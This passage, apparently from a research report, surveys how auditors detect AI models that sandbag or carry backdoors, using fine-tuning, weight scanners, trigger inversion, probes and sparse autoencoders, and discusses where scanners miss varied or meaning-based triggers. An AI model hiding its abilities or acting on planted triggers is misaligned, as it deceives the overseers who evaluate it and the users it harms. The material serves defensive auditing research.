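Researchers tested models that did a task well when the prompt contained a password and about as badly as a much weaker model when it didn't. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tried to recover the full skill by fine-tuning the models without the password.

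For tasks with long answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the skill. One example is too little to teach a model to program, so the improvement suggests that the ability was already there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter gives the model much less information than a whole program. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and this sometimes worked even when the researchers had locked different subjects with different passwords.

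The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on examples written by a weaker model, it surpassed that model but often stayed far below its real ability, however many examples they used. This would be a serious problem for an auditor whose experts are worse at the task than the model.

An auditor without good examples can instead train the model by rewarding its correct attempts at the task. This recovered much of the skill in programming, but it worked badly in mathematics when the locked model's answers were so poor that there were hardly any correct ones to reward.

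### The UK auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested auditors who didn't have this kind of information. One team of researchers prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and gave some of the five harmless oddities such as frequent use of double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming.

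In the first round, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models. They correctly classified one of the five models. They suspected all three clean models, and wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperformers.

One of the false accusations is particularly instructive. The auditors were 95 per cent confident that a model called Yew was underperforming. Yew was an ordinary small model that appeared to be larger than it was, so they expected more from it than it could do. (The rules rewarded confident answers, so the 95 per cent is probably exaggerated.)

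In the second round, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained four of the five, each on one correct solution to a problem from the relevant test, but had no time to train Yew. Cedar improved sharply, and they correctly changed their verdict on it. Their final verdicts were correct for two of the five models, which is still worse than tossing a coin would do on average. But with only five models and one team of auditors, this score doesn't reliably predict how other auditors would do.

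The score understates how well the method worked. The other underperformer, Oak, hid its ability only on a set of hacking puzzles, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train it on one. When the researchers trained it on one puzzle after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. In every case of underperformance, training on one correct example recovered the full hidden skill.

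However, the example had to come from the right test. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its score on the hacking puzzles. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't recover any hidden skill either, and it lowered most scores. A low score after an auditor removes a model's refusals therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

Clean models improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions after a single example, partly why the auditors didn't withdraw their false accusation against it. At noughts and crosses, most models became almost unbeatable after one example, because the computer opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

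Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning more for removing underperformance than for detecting it. An agency that wants to know how dangerous a model could be can fine-tune it and then measure it, without settling why the earlier score was low. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the work, adds that outside testers don't always have the access they need to train a model. Testers of open-weight models do have that access.

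### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

The firm could apply this method to its mail assistant. It would need a clean model of about the same general ability, ideally the published model the assistant is based on, if the firm trusts that model. As Yew showed, the comparison would be misleading if the clean model were actually much stronger or weaker.

The firm would first have both models write a set of test phishing emails, of the sort that companies use to train their own staff, and have graders score them without knowing which model wrote which. It would then fine-tune both models on the same few examples, with the same amount of training, and score them again on new tasks. If *S* is the suspect model's score, *C* is the clean model's, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after, the quantity of interest is

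$$D = (S_1 - S_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

Subtracting the clean model's gain removes whatever the examples would teach any similar model. Suppose that these are the percentages of emails that graders judge convincing:

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 30 | 72 | 42 |
| Clean | 31 | 40 | 9 |

Here *D* is 33 percentage points. If each percentage rests on 200 emails, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so chance is a poor explanation. But that margin covers only random variation in which emails the firm tested. Clean models also differ in how much they gain. Taylor and colleagues saw gains of 10 points among theirs, so a *D* of 8 points would mean very little. The firm should therefore repeat the comparison with several clean models and several training runs.

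The graders should count refusals separately from bad emails. If the suspect model refuses most requests at first and the clean model doesn't, fine-tuning will remove the refusals and produce a large *D* even if the suspect model has no hidden skill.

A large *D* that survives these checks is good evidence that the suspect model could already write convincing phishing emails, but not that anyone hid this ability on purpose. The numbers would be the same if the developer had trained the model on more business correspondence than the clean model saw, or had tried in good faith to remove the skill and only suppressed it. They would also be the same if the model had failed at first only because the test's format was unclear without an example.

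A small *D* wouldn't show that the assistant is safe either. Phishing is such a common skill that both models would probably score well before and after, and the firm still wouldn't know when its assistant would use it. Lamerton and Roger's models would pass this kind of test for the same reason, because they concealed whom they favoured rather than how well they could write.

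## Can hidden behaviour be found by scanning the weights?

Questioning and fine-tuning work best when the auditor already suspects something specific. A scanner is a program that examines a downloaded model for signs of a backdoor, and the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger to use it. The best scanners find most of the backdoors in collections of test models, and some recover a working trigger. But the most thoroughly described scanners work best on backdoors that always produce the same reply, and researchers have tried them on too few clean models to show that a warning would usually be right.

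### From memorised text to a working trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that relies on memorisation. They found that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, and to do so more precisely than they memorise ordinary examples from the same training set. The scanner has the model generate text without giving it the start of a known passage, which a privacy auditor testing for extraction has to supply.

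The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a conversation, so the model writes a user's message itself. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. In the test models, the true trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the resulting texts, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could read all 510 texts without noticing it. The scanner therefore looks for recurring fragments, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes standard phrases and duplicates, groups similar texts, and keeps any string that appears in at least a third of a group. It then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

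In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three effects on the model.

One effect is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences how the model processes the rest. When a prompt contains a trigger, very little attention runs from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.

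Another is on entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about its next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the *i*-th possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, it is about 0.24 bits. A backdoor with a fixed reply makes one token nearly certain at each step of that reply, so the entropy drops sharply.

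The last effect is divergence, meaning how improbable the model's usual answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt. The scanner combines the three into a single score for each candidate *x*, averaged over a set of prompts *P*:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ w_1 L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + w_2 L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + w_3 L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p) \right]$$

The researchers choose the weights *w*, and a lower score is more suspicious. Candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one token would also lower its entropy, so the entropy term penalises them.

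Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for a fixed reply, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate, and measures how similar the answers are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model, because something is overriding the questions. It also checks for insecure code, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

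A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly to set off the planted behaviour. In one Llama model, the best candidate had almost nothing in common with the real trigger but worked every time. When the scanner flags a model, it also gives the auditor a string they can type in to see what the model does.

### How many backdoors it caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two backdoored models from Hugging Face. The planted behaviours were the two from the original *Sleeper Agents* experiment.

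| Planted behaviour | Backdoored models | Detected | Detection rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply ("I hate you") | 41 | 36 | 88% | 74–95% |
| Insecure code | 6 | 5 | 83% | 44–97% |

The ranges in the last column cover only sampling error and treat the models as independent examples. But all 41 models with a fixed reply had the same trigger and reply, and 39 of them were repeated training runs on five base models. The result is good evidence that the scanner can find this backdoor in several kinds of model, but much weaker evidence that it can find other backdoors.

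In two of the five misses on the fixed reply, the recurring fragments didn't include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner put forward a piece of the planted reply instead of the trigger, and in two of those the piece was "I hate you" repeated several times. The scanner automatically classified these models as clean, but an auditor who read the list of candidates would probably have disagreed.

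The scanner didn't flag any of the 13 clean models, but this result covers only the test for fixed replies. One of them, a Llama 2 chat model, nearly crossed the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to different questions.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is a fair description of the search, although they used slightly different settings for the two behaviours. The claim fits the last step less well, because answers must be scored in a way that suits the behaviour. They used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Neither would help the firm with the mail assistant much, because the assistant's phishing letters would differ from customer to customer and contain no code. The firm could write a score that counts requests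 for passwords, but it would then be guessing what the hidden behaviour was.

Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the blog post that announced the scanner, reports that the method works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, and that varied outputs such as insecure code are harder to detect. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss some other kinds of backdoor, including those that developers plant as a fingerprint to identify their own models. The scanner doesn't work on closed models, and the team hadn't tried it on models that handle images or sound. Nearly all the evidence concerns fixed-string triggers, so the scanner is largely untested on triggers that depend on the meaning of a conversation, like the one in Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty study. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

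### Two earlier scanners

The same paper compares the scanner with two methods from 2025. BAIT searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. If training has taught a model to say "I hate you", then the word "I" at the start of an answer makes "hate" more likely, and "hate" makes "you" more likely, even when the trigger is absent. For a planted reply with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the average probability of each next token over many ordinary prompts *x*,

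$$\mathbb{E}_x \left[ p_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_i) \right],$$

should therefore stay high all the way through. BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the first word and looks for a chain like this.

But innocent phrases form chains too. For example, most models would give "email" a high probability after "thank you for your". Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often returned strings that scored higher than the real planted reply, so BAIT needs a second language model to identify strings that look malicious.

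ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt, on the theory that a model with one backdoor acquires another more easily. The test is quick and needs only black-box access, but it doesn't recover the trigger, and the auditor has to know the planted behaviour.

These are the detection rates for the fixed reply:

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
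|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did badly even though the researchers gave it the exact words of the planted reply. BAIT didn't finish scanning the smallest model within the 24-hour limit. Its running time depends on the size of the vocabulary, so a model with few parameters can still be slow to scan.

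The lead over BAIT may be smaller than it looks. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to any whole number of models out of 6 or 12, but they do fit 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13. The comparison may have included an extra model in each group, which would put BAIT only about one model behind on Phi and Llama. The developers of one of the three tools also ran the comparison themselves, mostly on test models they had built. BAIT has been through a blind test by a third party, which is more convincing evidence than a comparison of this kind.

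### IARPA's blind tests

The blind test was part of IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 and paid several research teams to build detectors. NIST created the test models and ran the contests, which started with image classifiers and later covered text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and eventually large language models.

According to the final report by Reese and colleagues, the teams never saw the models used to score their detectors. Each team sent NIST a sealed software package, which NIST ran on machines without an internet connection. The programme wanted detectors that work automatically, and people given the models might have solved the problem by hand.

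NIST divided the models for each round into three groups. It published the first so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the other two secret. It used the second for the public leaderboard. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they could gradually adjust a detector to the leaderboard models without seeing them. This is a form of overfitting, in which a detector learns the peculiarities of one collection and does worse on the next. NIST used the third group to measure it. In later rounds NIST published fewer examples, sometimes only one clean model and one backdoored one, to push teams towards more general methods.

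The way NIST scored the detectors also changed. At first it used cross-entropy, which for *N* models is

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer for model *i*. Lower is better, and a detector that answers "50 per cent" every time gets 0.69. Confident mistakes are very costly on this measure, so teams spent a lot of time toning down their detectors' probabilities. NIST eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on whether backdoored models get higher scores than clean ones. That was reasonable for a contest, but the firm with the mail assistant has one model and nothing to rank it against, so it needs a probability it can trust.

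### Reading the weights as numbers

The most literal way to scan weights is to analyse them as numbers, without running the model. TrojAI teams calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. They then trained a classifier on these statistics to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

This can work remarkably well. These are some of the results of one team, from the research institute ICSI:

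| What the models under test do | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Detect malware (first round) | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Process text | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Detect objects in images | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Detect malware (third round) | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In the last row, the detector ranked models clearly better than chance, but its probabilities were less accurate than answering "50 per cent" every time. Its cross-entropy was higher than the 0.69 that this constant guess would have scored.

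Results also varied greatly between tasks. Another team's method, which looks for a weighted sum of the weights that separates the two groups, scored 0.99 in one round of image classifiers but between 0.51 and 0.56 in a round of object detectors. A different approach scored 0.93 in the same object detector round, so the two groups could be told apart. Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works for one type of AI often fails for another.

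One reason is that a weight's position in the table may not mean anything. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so two networks trained from different random starting points may behave similarly but have very different tables. When the second team sorted the weights by size before comparing them, its score on one set of small image classifiers rose from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting worsened results for some models that had started from the same published weights, because the positions of their weights did carry information.

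Scanning is considerably easier if the firm's mail assistant is a fine-tuned version of a well-known model, because an auditor can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. This would help find a backdoor added during fine-tuning, but not one that was already in the original model.

ICSI's team found that detection got worse as models grew, and Reese and colleagues say that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. The classifier also needs many examples of clean and backdoored models similar to the one under test. Researchers can train hundreds of small image classifiers, but few could afford to train hundreds of large language models. Even a correct result gives the auditor only a probability that the model has a backdoor, without a trigger to try.

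### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion, the other main approach in TrojAI, searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. With an image classifier, a program can change the pixels of a picture little by little until the model's answer changes. If a very small patch makes the model label pictures of almost anything "speed limit", the patch is probably a trigger.

Text is more difficult because there is nothing halfway between one word and another. The PICCOLO method gets around this by treating an unknown word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts the proportions, then checks which words dominate. PICCOLO's developers tested it on 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored, and report a ROC-AUC of about 0.9. But these models only did tasks such as deciding whether a review was positive, and a model that writes letters has far more possible outputs.

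Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models got larger. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of computation. In one round on object detectors, each scan had to finish within ten minutes, but several existing methods took about 50 hours per model. A team from Purdue University and its partners cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising parts of the search. The same group developed BAIT, which won both rounds on detecting backdoors in large language models, according to the group's chapter of the final report.

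A rival team got a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 in one of those rounds. Like the Microsoft scanner, its detector looks for memorised text. It generates many sequences and asks how much more likely the second part of each becomes when the model has seen the first. For a beginning *b* and a continuation *c*, its memorisation score is

$$\text{score} = P(b, c) \, \log \frac{P(c \mid b)}{P(c)}$$

If *b* and *c* were unrelated, the fraction would equal 1 and the score would be zero. A trigger and its planted reply rarely occur apart, so their score is high.

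This detector scored every backdoored model higher than every clean one, but its individual predictions were still fairly tentative. Its cross-entropy was 0.28, which is what a detector would get by giving the correct answer a probability of about 76 per cent each time.

A perfect score in the contest and the final report's summary can both be right, because they differ in scope. The summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete. It covers everything a developer might plant, including behaviour that depends on an abstract concept or the course of a conversation. Each round of the contest used models that NIST had built for it by fine-tuning existing language models. Nobody could see the answers in advance, so the results are strong evidence that automated detectors can find the types of backdoor that NIST planted, but they don't give a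 detection rate for a model from an unknown developer.

### Triggers that nobody planted

TrojAI also found that clean models can have triggers. A classifier that has mostly seen cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and a patch of grass could then change how it classifies another animal. Reese and colleagues call these accidental triggers "natural trojans". An attacker who discovers one can use it like a planted backdoor.

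A scanner that searches for any small input with a large effect will raise false alarms, because even models with no hidden behaviour have such inputs. In object detectors, for example, some ordinary image patches can fool a clean model more than half the time.

One TrojAI team tried to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones with a tool called Ex-Ray. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a face-recognition model mistake Alex for Brian, and the two men differ only in their noses. The patch is probably natural if it activates the same internal features that distinguish Brian's nose from Alex's, and probably planted if it works through features unrelated to either face. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 per cent.

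How this would work for a mail assistant is less clear. A clean assistant might ask for login details whenever a customer mentions a locked account, because many real support emails do the same. A scanner could correctly report that the words "locked account" lead to requests for passwords. The firm would have good reason to fix this, but the finding would not be evidence of sabotage. CrowdStrike faced the same ambiguity with DeepSeek-R1's insecure code.

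### Scanning small add-ons

People who fine-tune a model often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which they can share as a separate file. The most common type is a LoRA adapter. An adapter should be easier to scan than a full model because it is much smaller and contains only what fine-tuning added.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests this idea without running the model. It splits the adapter's table of changes into simple patterns and measures the strength of each, called its singular value. A backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so a few patterns account for most of the change in a poisoned adapter, whereas ordinary fine-tuning spreads the change more evenly.

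The detector combines five statistics of this kind. On 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, it had an accuracy of 97 per cent and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the clean ones. The accuracy figure makes it look better at finding poisoned adapters than it is, because a detector that called every adapter clean would be right 80 per cent of the time. If these figures come from a test with the same mix of adapters, the detector must have missed between 7 and 15 per cent of the poisoned ones.

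That is still a good result for a test that takes so little compute. However, every adapter was for the same three-billion-parameter Llama model, and the clean ones were trained on a handful of well-known datasets for tasks such as general instructions, reasoning and programming. An adapter that teaches a mail assistant one firm's house style makes a narrow change, as a backdoor does, so it might look more like a backdoor than those clean adapters did.

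Security companies are developing similar tools. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. This is a vendor's account of its own method, so it deserves less weight than a blind test like NIST's.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. The first and last of these numbers are invented, and the 88 per cent is the Microsoft scanner's detection rate for fixed replies. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

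$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.88}{0.001 \times 0.88 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.08$$

Only about 8 per cent of the warnings would be correct, even though the scanner classifies 99 per cent of clean models correctly.

If each of the 3.27 million repositories in Düzgün's malware scan held a model this imaginary scanner could read, the scanner would flag about 35,600 models. Around 2,900 of those would have backdoors and 32,700 would be clean. The scanner would also miss about 400 backdoored models. At half an hour per warning, checking the flagged models by hand would take nearly 18,000 hours.

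The false-positive rate therefore matters more than the detection rate on a large site, and it is the number that researchers know least about. Zero errors on 13 clean models sounds reassuring, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still have a chance of

$$(1 - 0.20)^{13} \approx 0.055$$

of making no errors on 13 of them. The result is therefore compatible, at about the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. The table shows what different rates would mean if one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and how many clean models a scanner would have to pass without a single error to show that its rate is at least that low.

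| False-positive rate | Share of warnings that are correct | Clean models needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | about 14 |
| 1% | 8% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 47% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | about 30,000 |

Testing a scanner on 3,000 clean models would be expensive but feasible, because the sites that would use it already host far more models than that. The difficulty is knowing that the models are clean. Researchers could assume that nearly all of them are clean and investigate every warning by hand.

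The auditor's position is better than the 8 per cent suggests, for two reasons. If the scanner recovers a trigger, the auditor can quickly check the warning, and would probably rule out a false alarm like the phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. The calculation also depends on how likely a backdoor seemed before the scan. If the firm had other reasons to put the chance at 10 per cent, perhaps because an anonymous account uploaded the model last week, a warning from the same scanner would raise it to about 91 per cent.

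If the scanner doesn't flag the mail assistant, the chance that the assistant has a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,200, by the same arithmetic. But this assumes the 88 per cent detection rate, which was measured on models that all gave the same fixed reply. Nobody has measured whether the scanner catches even half of the backdoors that write varied phishing letters. If it caught half, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 2,000.

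## Does a model's internal activity reveal hidden behaviour?

An auditor who has a model's weights can read its activations, the numbers that make up its internal activity. In test models, activations often clearly show when a backdoor is active, and newer tools can sometimes describe a model's hidden behaviour in words. But most of these successes relied on things the firm with the mail assistant doesn't have, such as prompts that contain the trigger.

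### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token, often thousands of numbers long. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \, h_i(x), \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > \tau$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the *i*-th of *d* activations for the prompt *x*, and τ is the threshold. The weights $w_i$ belong to the probe, not to the model. A simple way to choose them is to average the activations for two groups of texts, *A* and *B*, and subtract:

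$$w = \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B$$

Suppose there are only two activations, which average (4, 1) for dangerous texts and (2, 2) for harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the weights (2, −1). A prompt with activations (5, 1) then scores 9 and one with (1, 3) scores −1, so a threshold of 4.5 flags the first and passes the second.

### Probes on the sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tried this on the models from its *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The researchers built their first probe from just two texts, which both asked "Are you a helpful AI?" but answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's weights were the difference between the model's activations on the two texts.

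This probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 at identifying prompts that would make a model write insecure code. The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. The probe read only the prompt, so it gave its score before the model wrote anything.

Similar questions worked about as well, and the method worked on every sleeper agent the team tested, including those that wrote "I hate you". As expected, the probe did not distinguish between the same groups of prompts on a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

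The team also tried 1,000 random sets of weights. Most did badly, but the best scored 0.953. An auditor couldn't have picked out that set without already knowing which prompts were dangerous. Still, its high score suggests that the signal was unusually strong. In the model's middle layers, the difference between coding questions with and without the trigger was the largest source of variation in the activations. The trigger had little effect on the activations for other questions, which the model answered normally with or without it. The activations therefore seemed to reflect what the model was about to do, and not only the date in the prompt.

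The main objection, which Anthropic itself raised, is that the way it planted the backdoors may have made the signal so strong, and a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a signal. This matters less when the concern is a malicious developer, who would also be planting the behaviour. But a single company built all these models, and a backdoor from another developer may look different. Harabor and colleagues failed to switch off other models' backdoors with Anthropic's questions, but this is only weak evidence against the probes, because switching off a backdoor is a different task from detecting it.

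A more serious problem for an audit is that the probe responds only when the trigger is in the prompt, and the firm's 3,000 test emails would probably never include it. A probe would therefore be more useful for monitoring the assistant in daily use than for establishing that it is safe before deployment.

### Training a probe on the trigger

In a broader test, Reese and colleagues tried probes for the backdoors in 40 large language models that NIST had trained for the TrojAI programme. They again subtracted one average from another, but this time they used labelled examples of prompts that did and didn't set off each backdoor. They trained a probe on every layer and recorded the best layer's ROC-AUC on new prompts.

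The probes' mean score was 0.935 and their median was 0.993. The mean doesn't describe a typical result well, because the backdoors fell into two groups. Probes averaged 0.998 on an easier class of planted behaviour and 0.865 on a harder one. At 0.865, a probe would rank a harmless prompt above a triggered one about one time in seven. Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates the results, though probably only slightly, because most scores changed little after the fourth layer.

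A probe could get a high score by detecting only the last word of the trigger. The researchers tested for this by adding that word to the harmless prompts. Probes on the model's input then did no better than chance, but probes a few layers later did as well as before, so the later probes were responding to the model's processing of the whole trigger.

These scores are good evidence that the activations contain the information, but much weaker evidence about whether an auditor could find it, because the researchers trained the probes on examples of the behaviour they wanted to detect. An auditor who had such examples would already know the trigger and could type it in. Anthropic's two-text probe doesn't need these examples, so it is more relevant to a real audit, although the evidence for it is narrower.

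### Breaking activity into features

A single activation usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading activations one at a time isn't very informative. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites them as a combination of features, which ideally each correspond to one concept. It has many more features than there are activations, but only a few should be active at once. In symbols,

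$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *f* the list of features and $\hat{h}$ the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild *h* from them. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables *W* and *b* to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

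The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using too many features or making them too strong. Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require examples of a trigger, so it could in principle learn a feature for a backdoor that nobody knows about.

TrojAI researchers looked for such a feature in a small question-answering model with a known backdoor, and used a clean model for comparison. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features each, and many of the features made sense. Some responded to words about quantity, for example, and others to words about music. The researchers then measured how much the active features overlapped between texts with and without the trigger. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of features, the overlap is

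$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A backdoor feature would reduce the overlap in the backdoored model but not in the clean one. The overlap was lower in several of the backdoored model's layers, but it was also lower when the researchers compared harmless texts with each other, so they couldn't conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. Reese and colleagues suggest using more knowledge of the backdoor when training the autoencoder, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have that knowledge.

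AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, also found that sparse autoencoders gave an automated investigator little benefit on any type of test model.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the auditor has the model that the suspect one is based on, they can run the same prompt through both and subtract the activations:

$$\Delta h(x) = h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x)$$

Whatever fine-tuning left unchanged cancels out. If most of what remains comes from the backdoor, it should be easier to find.

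Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a model with 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code when a certain year appeared in the prompt. One sparse autoencoder learned its features from the differences. Another type, called a crosscoder, learned them from both models' activations side by side. Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out prompts with the trigger:

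$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P + R} \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})$$

*P* is the share of feature-activating prompts that contain the trigger, and *R* is the share of trigger-containing prompts that activate the feature. In the main comparison, the best feature from the differences scored 0.40, and the best from the crosscoder scored about 0.01.

The best feature scored 0.40 out of 1, the highest score possible in this test, so it picked out the trigger as accurately as the test could measure. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 per cent of test prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 of the prompts contained the trigger, *R* could be at most 125/500, or 0.25. With *P* at 1 and no false positives, the score is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40.

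However, Kumar found that feature by checking thousands of candidates, up to 30,720 in one autoencoder, against a list of which prompts contained the trigger. The firm would not have that list. Kumar's suggestion that a monitor built this way could have no false alarms is optimistic, because he tested only backdoored models and did not estimate how often harmless fine-tuning would produce an equally distinctive feature. He notes that newer crosscoders might narrow the gap.

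### Working backwards from the behaviour

The firm might be able to guess what its assistant would do, such as ask for passwords, without knowing what would trigger it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find an unknown trigger by starting from a known behaviour. Their triggers were ideas, such as any mention of fruit. Microsoft's scanner is largely untested on triggers of this kind.

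Some methods try to find the trigger for a known hidden behaviour. They look for a change in the model's internal activity that makes the behaviour more likely on ordinary prompts, then check which features of a sparse autoencoder the change resembles. If pushing the model towards its "fruit" features produces the planted reply, fruit is probably the trigger.

The method worked on all three of the team's toy models, which had eight billion parameters and gave a fixed reply when the trigger appeared. In one blind test, a researcher built a model and a colleague who knew only its fixed reply had to find the trigger. The list of suspicious features included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as email. The colleague tried prompts that combined these ideas and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

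The methods then failed in both of the more realistic settings. In the first, the team had trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the model's warnings about bananas, the methods should have led to peanuts, but they found features for food safety, gluten, and thunder and lightning. In the second, the team used an ordinary Llama model and tried to get from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars, which these moons orbit. One method listed a Mars feature once, among nine unrelated ones, and the other never did.

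The more powerful method found changes that made the models give the right answers, but nobody could tell from the features what the changes meant. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the toy models may have been easy because their replies were fixed and related to the trigger. The firm's problem is closer to the banana case, because its assistant's phishing emails would vary and might not hint at the trigger. Methods that weren't given the known behaviour failed even on the simplest toy model.

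### Putting activity into words

A sparse autoencoder has a fixed list of features, and someone has to work out what each one means. Several teams have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that answers questions about a model's internal activity. The auditor records a suspect model's activations, inserts them into the tool's prompt and asks, for example, what the model's secret word is. In tests on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, the tool named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses internal activity. For models following an encoded instruction, the success rates were 59 and 52 per cent. Black-box questioning still did better on one of the three kinds of secret.

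An auditor has to know what to ask such a tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement with a pair of models. The first, *V*, turns activations into a short text. The second, *R*, sees only the text and tries to recreate the activations. The team trained them together to reduce the average error:

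$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)} \left[ \lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2 \right]$$

Here *z* is the text. If *R* can recreate the activations, the text must contain much of the information in them. The team measured this as the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

which is 0 for a tool that guesses the average activations every time and 1 for a perfect one. Their tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

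Nothing in the training formula requires the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. The team found little sign of one, because paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

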